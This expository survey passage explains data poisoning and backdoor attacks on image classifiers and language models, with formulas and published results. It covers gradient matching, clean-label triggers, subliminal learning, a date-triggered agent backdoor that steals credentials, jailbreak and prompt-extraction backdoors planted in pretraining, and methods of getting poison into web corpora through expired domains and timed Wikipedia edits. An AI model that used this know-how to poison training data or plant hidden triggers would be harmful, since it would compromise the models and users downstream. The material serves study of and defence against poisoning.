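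All the planted behaviours were simple: gibberish, a change of language, compliance with a request. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex one. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that issues commands to a computer, so that once the system date reached a certain year, it would add a command that steals the user's credentials. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign conversations separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a reliable backdoor, even when there were so few benign conversations that 750 poisoned ones would have made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

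Attack success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the number needed was larger than 250. This comparison is loose because the model, the stage of training and the definition of success all differ. The amount of benign data also varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 conversations, which is a much weaker test of dilution than a hundredfold range. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

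### Room for a second rule

In the toy example, the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data because $b$ is inactive there. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this observation as a theorem. It assumes that the learner fits every training example and that the trigger doesn't change an input's true class. It defines "memorization capacity" as the number of separate sets of abnormal inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still classifying all normal inputs correctly. If the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, no such attack can succeed. If it is at least one, an attacker with enough poisoned examples succeeds regardless of how many clean examples there are. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once.

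A linear classifier has capacity for a backdoor if normal data leave some directions unused. When each input consists of $d$ numbers but normal data vary in only $s$ directions, at least $d - s$ directions are spare, and a trigger can use any of them. The sticker in the toy example and the corner pixel that is dark in every clean MNIST digit are both such directions. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random direction will usually work, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The capacity is zero if the classifier's boundary passes through the origin and normal data fill a solid region around that point, because any shift of the boundary would then misclassify some normal inputs.

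The theorem explains why a backdoor is possible better than it explains the figure of 250. The number of poisoned examples in the proof does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the flexibility of the classifier, and language models are extremely flexible. That number guarantees success, so an attack may need far fewer. The proof also assumes that the model fits all of its training data, but a language model doesn't fit every document it is trained on.

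Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied instead how strong a trigger has to be. In a model that only adjusts how it weighs fixed features, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ as the poisoned share $\pi$ shrinks. If the model also learns a feature, that feature lines up with the trigger and responds to the square of its strength, so the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. Clean accuracy stays the same to first order in $\pi$. The analysis covers a single artificial neuron fitted to unlimited data, where poison can only be measured as a share, so it can explain why a tiny share is enough but not why the share stops mattering.

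Training with a stronger trigger can make the attack less effective. If the sticker in the toy example counted as $t = 2$ during training, $b = 4$ would be enough to fit the poisoned examples with 98% confidence. A normal sticker with $t = 1$ would then add only 4 to the score and leave the classifier at 50%. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights and a fixed trigger at test time, attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger and then falls. The paper also reports the same curve in an ordinary image network with 5% of its data poisoned. The most effective triggers lay in the directions in which the clean data vary least. When data vary a little in every direction, these are the closest thing to a spare direction.

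### What a trigger does inside a language model

Even when a trigger uses a spare direction in the input, the network may not handle it with a separate mechanism. In BadNets, some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. The evidence from language models is more mixed, and the best of it comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German.

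In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the attention heads responsible for the trigger's effect. Attention heads are small components, many in each layer, that carry information from one token's position to another. They ran a model on English text with a fake trigger, replaced a single head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the method without triggers, comparing English text with text written in French or German.

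The two tests shared three to six of their ten most influential heads, which is 18% to 43% of all heads on either list. Chance would give almost no overlap. The trigger thus relies partly on heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Disabling the shared heads damaged the model's German both with and without the trigger, but the same test on French showed no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French has become a default because there was so much French training data. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

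*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Between layers 3 and 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger's tokens into the last position of the input, and none contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in an unusual form. In most of these layers, simple classifiers that detect French in the model's internal values label the text English, although corrupting the last position at any layer destroys the backdoor. In the final layer, a block that transforms each position separately turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

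Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal runs at right angles to the model's normal representation of French, but their geometric check could not confirm this because the direction for normal French is poorly defined in those layers. The failure of the French detectors is better supported. It also matters more in practice, because a defender who looks for signs of French in the middle of the network would miss the trigger. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time with its three words in any order except the full reverse.

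*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that backdoors can share machinery. The researchers planted eight backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, while the same amount of training on clean text left the French one intact. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

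### When clean data make a backdoor stronger

Some clean data help the attacker, although the toy model has so far treated them only as harmless. Give the classifier a third weight $k$, which it adds to every score. If all the training examples are stop signs with stickers and the label "speed limit", raising $k$ fits them as well as raising $b$, and nothing in the data shows whether the sticker is responsible for the label. Clean stop signs with correct labels keep $k$ low, so the classifier has to raise $b$ to fit the poisoned examples. BadNets provided this contrast by adding each triggered digit to a training set that still contained the original.

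*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor forms only if the training data contrasts examples with and without the trigger. The main experiment used the fact that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the trait is not visible there. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

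| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 obsolete bird names for "Michael" | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule, under an instruction asking for this | Gives broadly misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

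Longer training does not explain the German result, because as many steps on the poison alone still gave 0%, and twenty times as much poison gave at most 4%. In the third experiment, every training set had 970 examples, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones. Misaligned answers still more than doubled with a fifth of the poison. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%. In the digit experiment, the patch almost always worked on digits 0 to 4, with or without clean data. Adding clean data extended the patch's effect to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

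Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has one weight for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. With poison alone the two always occur together, and training attaches the trait to the task because the task is the larger feature and needs a smaller change of weight. The test questions are ordinary conversation, so the trait never shows. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

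$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are how strongly training holds the task weight and the trigger weight near their original values, and $q$ measures how closely the clean data match the poisoned data apart from the trigger, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 3% with the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean lists added. No amount of clean data can raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment.

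Other tests fit the formula. Removing the names from all the examples brought the German answers to zero, as did replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions, which offer no contrast. Contrary to the formula, a second model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments involved fine-tuning small language models, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining.

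In the agent runs of Pallakonda and colleagues that had enough poison to plant the behaviour, contrast with benign conversations kept it tied to its trigger. Of 36 backdoored agents with at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 31 issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of 27 agents with more poisoned than benign conversations, only 7 stayed within that 2%.

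An attacker who contributes to a large dataset doesn't have to supply this contrast, because everyone else's ordinary examples provide it. A developer who checks a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone removes the contrast, and may find nothing wrong with data that would plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

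## Poisoned examples whose labels are correct

The first backdoor attacks used mislabelled training images, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit" or a face labelled with another person's name. A checker can find such images without looking at the whole training set. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, including 100 BadNets-style poisoned images, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, and their labels were obviously wrong.

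Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels to find. The attacker changes an image so slightly that a person still sees the same thing in it, so its label stays correct. An outsider who cannot control the labels can also use this method. However, a network normally learns only what it should from a correctly labelled image, which makes the attack difficult.

### Colliding features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, solved this for targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the network to call a dog. The attacker starts from a base image $b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog. Let $f(x)$ be the network's features for an image $x$, meaning the values in the last layer before the classification. The poisoned image is

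$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the image's features towards the fish's, while the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. Both terms can be small at once because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the features.

In the simplest kind of transfer learning, the features stay fixed and the victim trains only the final layer, which draws a flat boundary between "dog" and "fish" in feature space. The poison's features place it among the fish, but it is correctly labeled "dog", so training turns the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too, although it was never in the training data.

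Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image among about 1,800 clean ones, and it always succeeded. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Shafahi and colleagues don't expect a perfect success rate on other tasks, because here the final layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 examples, which was enough capacity to fit any single poisoned image.

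A single poison failed when the victim trained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. Training changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was and the boundary hardly moved.

To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisons from different base images, blending a faint copy of the target into each as a watermark at 30% opacity. The network then had trouble separating the target from all of them, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs. A 30% watermark is close to what a checker would notice, and some of the other poisoned images looked more distorted.

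Feature collision also requires the attacker to know $f$, because two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by surrounding the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. If all the poisons are on one side of a flat boundary, any weighted average of them is too. The attacker no longer needs an exact collision, and can optimise the poisons against several networks at once.

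### Matching gradients

An attacker who could mislabel data would add the target to the training set with the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for making correctly labelled images have nearly the same effect on the weights. The attack works on networks trained from scratch.

Let $x^t$ be the target, $z^{adv}$ the label the attacker wants for it, and $\delta_i$ the change to training image $i$. The attacker may change only a small number $P$ of the images, and no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The task is then to solve

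$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta(\delta)}(x^t), z^{adv}\right)$$

where $\Theta(\delta)$ stands for the weights that minimise the ordinary training loss after each image $x_i$ has become $x_i + \delta_i$.

This is a two-level problem because the attacker chooses $\delta$, and the victim's training then produces weights $\Theta(\delta)$ that depend on it. Biggio and colleagues could calculate this dependence for a support vector machine. For a deep network, the attacker would have to trace the effect of every pixel through all of training. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, traced it through a few steps at a time, which by Geiping and colleagues' count still took as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training.

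Their shortcut uses gradients. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a training step changes the weights. Write $g_{adv}$ for the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and $g_{poison}$ for the sum of the gradients that the poisoned images do produce:

$$g_{adv} = \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x^t), z^{adv}\right), \qquad g_{poison} = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i + \delta_i), z_i\right)$$

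The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, holds its weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv}, g_{poison} \rangle}{\|g_{adv}\| \, \|g_{poison}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the angle is small, a step that improves the network on the poisoned dogs also makes it more likely to classify the target as a dog.

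The attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the victim's weights, but the weights change throughout training, so the alignment is not guaranteed to last. Geiping and colleagues measured it while a victim trained and found that the average cosine stayed above zero throughout. In a run without poison it was negative, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the attacker's label.

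On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a standard 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and feature collision in 1.25%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, gradient matching fooled a newly trained network 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison.

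The attacker must anticipate how the victim handles the images. Many developers use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips pictures during training. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, and applying the same random changes while making the poison raised it to 91.25%. The attack was much weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network of undisclosed design on a customer's data. The attacker's label was among the five most likely labels in all five runs but came first in only one, even though the pixel changes could be four times as large as in the main ImageNet test. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which unlearning algorithms failed to remove this poison even with a full list of the poisoned images, and only retraining without those images worked.

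### Backdoors with correct labels

A backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Tsipras and colleagues tried the obvious approach on CIFAR-10, adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the attacker's class. Even with a quarter of that class poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. The reason is clear in the two-weight classifier, where a real speed-limit sign with a sticker starts with an error of only 0.02, compared with 0.98 for a mislabelled stop sign, so training on it hardly changes the sticker's weight.

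They solved this by making the poisoned images hard to classify without the trigger. Before adding it, they perturbed each image to raise the loss of a separately trained network, but kept the change small enough that the label still looked right. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the trigger worked more than half the time for half of the classes. The poisoned network's loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that it had learned to rely on the trigger. The trigger was a clearly visible black-and-white square. A fainter version needed about 300 images, and the attacker could use the full-strength square at test time, as Chen and colleagues had done with their blended dots.

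Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data by applying feature collision to pictures that carry it. To make a network mistake unicycles for partridges, the attacker pastes a small coloured patch on photographs of unicycles, then adjusts photographs of partridges until their features match those of the patched unicycles. The victim sees only partridges, labelled "partridge". With 100 poisoned images added to the 800 clean images of the target class, classifiers trained to distinguish two such categories were right on 98.2% of clean images but only 43.7% of triggered ones. BadNets poison, which has wrong labels and a visible patch, lowered accuracy on triggered images only slightly further, to 42.4%. In both cases the victim retrained only the final layer. In a variant that matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy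 on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained one layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained three.

### The same attacks under other conditions

Each of these papers used its own network, data and training method. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of the attacks under roughly their original conditions, confirmed that they worked, and then changed one condition at a time.

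Standard training practices made the attacks much less successful. With data augmentation and the usual training algorithm, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the attack that surrounds the target fell from 88% to 19%. The hidden trigger attack fell from 69% to 18% on a more modern network. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut feature collision to 7%, so the attack is unlikely to make a camera misread a real object from an unknown angle. Some of the supposedly clean poisoned images were visibly altered, including a cat that had become unrecognisable. The researchers also found no consistent trend when they varied the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned, and concluded that a percentage alone is a poor measure of an attacker's budget.

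They then proposed a benchmark with randomly chosen targets and a limit of 8 on the change to any pixel. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. "Fixed features" means the victim trained only the final layer.

| Attack | Original conditions | Fixed features, known to attacker | Fixed features, unknown to attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
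| Surrounding the target | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Gradient matching | not rebuilt | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The drop across a row has several causes. One is that the limit of 8 also applies to the trigger, so the clean-label backdoor had to use a far fainter pattern than the one its inventors mainly tested. The low scores are still fair evidence that the first four attacks, as published, posed little danger to a developer who trained a network from scratch in the ordinary way. The exception is gradient matching, for which Geiping and colleagues report 29.67% on this benchmark, and 40.67% when they made the poison with six networks of three designs.

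Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, combined gradient matching with the hidden trigger. Their poison imitates the average gradient of many triggered images with the attacker's label, rather than the gradient of one mislabelled target. They also chose the images with the largest gradients to poison, and retrained their own network on the poison several times while crafting it, so that the final version would work on a network trained on it. Both additions raised the success rate, which on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned was 34% with neither and 85% with both. In a direct comparison across three network designs, the attack averaged 80%, and the two earlier clean-label backdoors averaged about 4%. On ImageNet, it reached 44% with 0.05% of the data poisoned.

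These tests allowed pixel changes of up to 16. At the benchmark's limit of 8, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 37%. Success averaged about 30% when the attacker prepared the poison on one network design and the victim used another, but rose to more than 50% when the attacker prepared it on several designs. Souri and colleagues warn that results vary widely between pairs of classes, from almost total success to very little. Later clean-label backdoors can therefore work on networks trained from scratch, but they still depend on the attacker guessing the victim's set-up reasonably well.

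### Harmless text, harmful model

Attackers can't change a word by an invisible amount, so they have to hide their poison from readers in other ways, such as writing examples that read naturally. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 language models on them. Each poisoned example was a competent response to a creative writing task that also mentioned, say, a Central American country. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack put such a word into more than 70% of the model's poems, while the word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks on average. The attack needs no separate trigger because the task itself sets off the behaviour. However, some versions wrote the word in capitals or used it five times per example, which a person reading the ten examples together could well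 notice.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues left the unwanted behaviour out of the training data. They relied on a model's tendency to generalize broadly from narrow examples. After fine-tuning on outdated names for bird species, a model also responded on other subjects as if it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. For an attack, they wrote 90 facts that match Hitler's biography. Each was harmless and fitted many other people, but a model trained on all of them adopted his persona.

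The same paper introduces the inductive backdoor, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the training data. In the *Terminator* films, the robot is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the sequels. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the robot's good conduct in the sequels. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals. It had learned from its earlier training what the robot does in 1984, and fine-tuning only had to teach it which character it was playing. Searching the fine-tuning data for malicious content would find nothing. However, the attacker has less choice of trigger and behaviour, because the model must already link the two before fine-tuning.

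A reader could work out what those 90 facts have in common, but the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) contain no such clue. A "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that broke strict formatting rules and used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same protocol, gives the size of this dataset as 10,000 sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

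This works only if the teacher and the student share the same base model, Cloud and colleagues found. A short calculation shows why that might matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $v$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs for some input change with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jv$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^\top J v$, and the part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

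$$v^\top J^\top J v = \|Jv\|^2 \geq 0$$

No input makes this negative, so imitating the teacher, even on lists of numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer. The argument fails for a student with a different starting point, because its $J$ is different. The calculation also can't fully explain the experiment, because it covers only small steps and a teacher with altered weights, whereas the owl-loving teacher was only given an instruction.

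In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), other researchers replicated the basic result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with somewhat different numbers. The cause is still unsettled. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The paper also notes that OpenAI, whose models showed the effect most reliably, doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Most of the traits were simple, and according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 journal version, the researchers don't yet know how more complex traits would transfer.

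Subliminal learning alone gives the student a trait that is always present. To turn that trait into a backdoor, the attacker has to tie it to a trigger, as Clarke and colleagues did with the number lists for "Michael". The attacker also has to know which base model the victim will train. This is easy to find out when the victim fine-tunes a popular open model.

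## The same method at each stage of language-model training

A poisoned stop sign pairs a picture with the wrong label. Text has no labels of that kind, but in pretraining every token acts as the label for the text before it. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\Theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is large when the model gave the actual next tokens low probabilities. If unwanted text comes straight after the trigger in a document, lowering this loss teaches the model to produce that text after the trigger. The later stages have other objectives, and the attacker has to write a different kind of example for each.

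| Stage | What training minimises or rewards | What the attacker inserts | Who could insert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Minimises the error in predicting each next token | Documents that put unwanted text after the trigger, or that state a rule linking the two | Anyone whose web pages or edits a crawler collects |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Minimises the error in predicting a given response to an instruction | Instructions containing the trigger, each with the unwanted response | The author of a public dataset, a data supplier, or a website on which an agent records training examples |
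| Preference learning | Minimises the error in predicting which of two answers a person preferred | Comparisons with the trigger in the prompt that rank the worse answer higher | An annotator, or a user whose ratings the developer collects |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model's own answers according to a score | Tasks containing the trigger, with a scoring program that favours the unwanted answer | A supplier of tasks or scoring programs |

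Attackers with no connection to the developer can poison only the first stage in the table. An attacker with access to the later stages can have a larger effect with less poisoned data, but developers often check the data for those stages by hand.

### Getting text into a web corpus

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there.

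One attack exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Publishers leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them later. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can take over the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2022, researchers looked for expired domains in ten such datasets and sorted those for sale by the number of images each dollar would buy. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

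The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, which are already in the published list. Earlier work had found that poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for some attacks, but it assumed the attacker could change both. A buyer can partly make up for not controlling the captions by choosing domains whose captions suit the attack.

The other way is to poison text by timing edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and developers train on it. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot program copies articles in a fixed, documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a particular article and edit that article just beforehand. Volunteers then repair the live page, but the snapshot keeps the malicious version.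 *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) quotes Carlini and colleagues' conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, which makes it a more valuable target than its size suggests.

Both methods have remedies that are fairly easy to apply. A dataset's publisher can list a hash of each picture so that users can detect a replacement, but this check also rejects a picture that its owner has merely resized. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Wikipedia could visit its articles in random order, or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

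Neither remedy helps if the page was already malicious when the crawler first fetched it. Someone who puts up a website and waits for a crawler doesn't need an expired domain or precise timing, though they can't be sure that the page will end up in a training set. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

### Poisoned pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested what such an outsider could achieve against a model that is later trained on clean chat data. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by preference learning.

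The poisoned documents were imitation transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant. An outsider cannot write them in the developer's own format, because chat models mark the start of each turn with special tokens that ordinary web text doesn't produce. The researchers therefore wrote the transcripts in plain-text versions of five other models' formats and relied on the target model applying what it learned from them to its own format.

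They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

- After the trigger, the model answers in gibberish. A website owner could use this to make its pages useless to a chatbot that looks them up.
- After the trigger, the model repeats everything before it, including any confidential instructions from the company running the chatbot.
- After the trigger, the model complies with a harmful request.
- Without any trigger, the model always prefers one product to another, or states a false fact, such as that California is larger than Texas.

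The gibberish attack worked best. After both stages of clean training, some poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and on prompts without the trigger they did so no more often than unpoisoned models. The second attack extracted more of the hidden text than a handwritten request did from an unpoisoned model. The product preferences and false facts also survived. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it leaves any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, a weak standard that the gibberish attack far exceeds.

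The harmful-request attack did not persist through later training. In the paper's example from the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger produced rambling text instead of the requested speech. The attack probably failed because safety training pairs harmful requests with acceptable answers, which directly counteracts the planted behaviour, whereas ordinary chat training contains nothing like a request that ends in a trigger and gets gibberish in reply.

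The gibberish attack persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens in these experiments. Souly and colleagues' 250-document result for a similar attack suggests that a larger corpus would not require more poisoned data.

The researchers added their poison to a finished corpus, so they didn't test whether it would pass the filters that developers apply to web text. Graf and colleagues (2026) later found that such content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

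### Poisoned instructions

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss has the same form as in pretraining, but it usually covers only the tokens of the response $y$ to an instruction $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\Theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Poisoning instruction-tuning data is the closest match to BadNets. The attacker puts the trigger in the instruction and writes the exact response they want the model to produce later. A single example therefore trains the model on every token of the unwanted answer.

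*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) showed that the effect spreads beyond the poisoned tasks. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, such as a politician's name. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, the model treated text containing the phrase as negative, or failed to produce usable output for it, across many tasks absent from its training data. Instruction tuning is supposed to produce this kind of generalization, since developers want a model trained on summarizing and translating to follow other instructions too.

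*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a later attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, which makes the model act as though the user had added a hidden instruction. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers to questions beginning with "OpenAI" from 0% to 40%.

How the loss is computed can matter as much as the data. When Sun and colleagues included the instruction's tokens in the loss as well as the response's, their attack on creative writing tasks became much less successful. That may be because the response then makes up a smaller part of the loss. Their attack also worked less often on longer texts. The planted word appeared in 34% of outputs of about 100 words, but in 12% of those of about 1,000 words.

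Companies often fine-tune on datasets downloaded from public repositories, so an attacker may only need to publish a poisoned dataset that others find useful. The poison can also spread to other models, because many developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a process called distillation. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which a bias planted with as few as 25 poisoned examples passed to the smaller model and became stronger there.

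### A reversed preference

In preference learning, the attacker doesn't write the answer that the model will give. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two answers, a harmful one $y_h$ and a safe one $y_s$, and marks the better one. The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(y_h \text{ preferred to } y_s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_h) - r(x, y_s)$$

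Honest annotators prefer the safe answer, which pushes $\Delta$ below zero. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who adds the trigger to harmful prompts and marks the harmful answer as better. These comparisons raise $\Delta$ on triggered prompts. Once it rises above zero, the reward model has a backdoor and ranks harmful answers to those prompts above safe ones.

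The public does not talk to the reward model, though. Reinforcement learning still has to pass the preference on to the policy, its name for the language model that gives the answers. It rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_0$, with a strength $\beta$. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form, and in it the odds of the harmful answer are

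$$\frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} \; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose only these two answers are possible and the starting model gives the harmful one 1% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 99. The harmful answer becomes more likely than the safe one only when $\Delta$ exceeds $\beta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$. When $\Delta$ is between zero and $4.6\beta$, the attack has made the reward model score the harmful answer higher, but the policy still usually gives the safe one.

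Even a large $\Delta$ may not be enough, because the formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough. The policy learns only from its own answers. If 1% of the prompts in reinforcement learning carry the trigger, and the model answers 1% of those harmfully, only one answer in 10,000 earns the reward the attacker wants.

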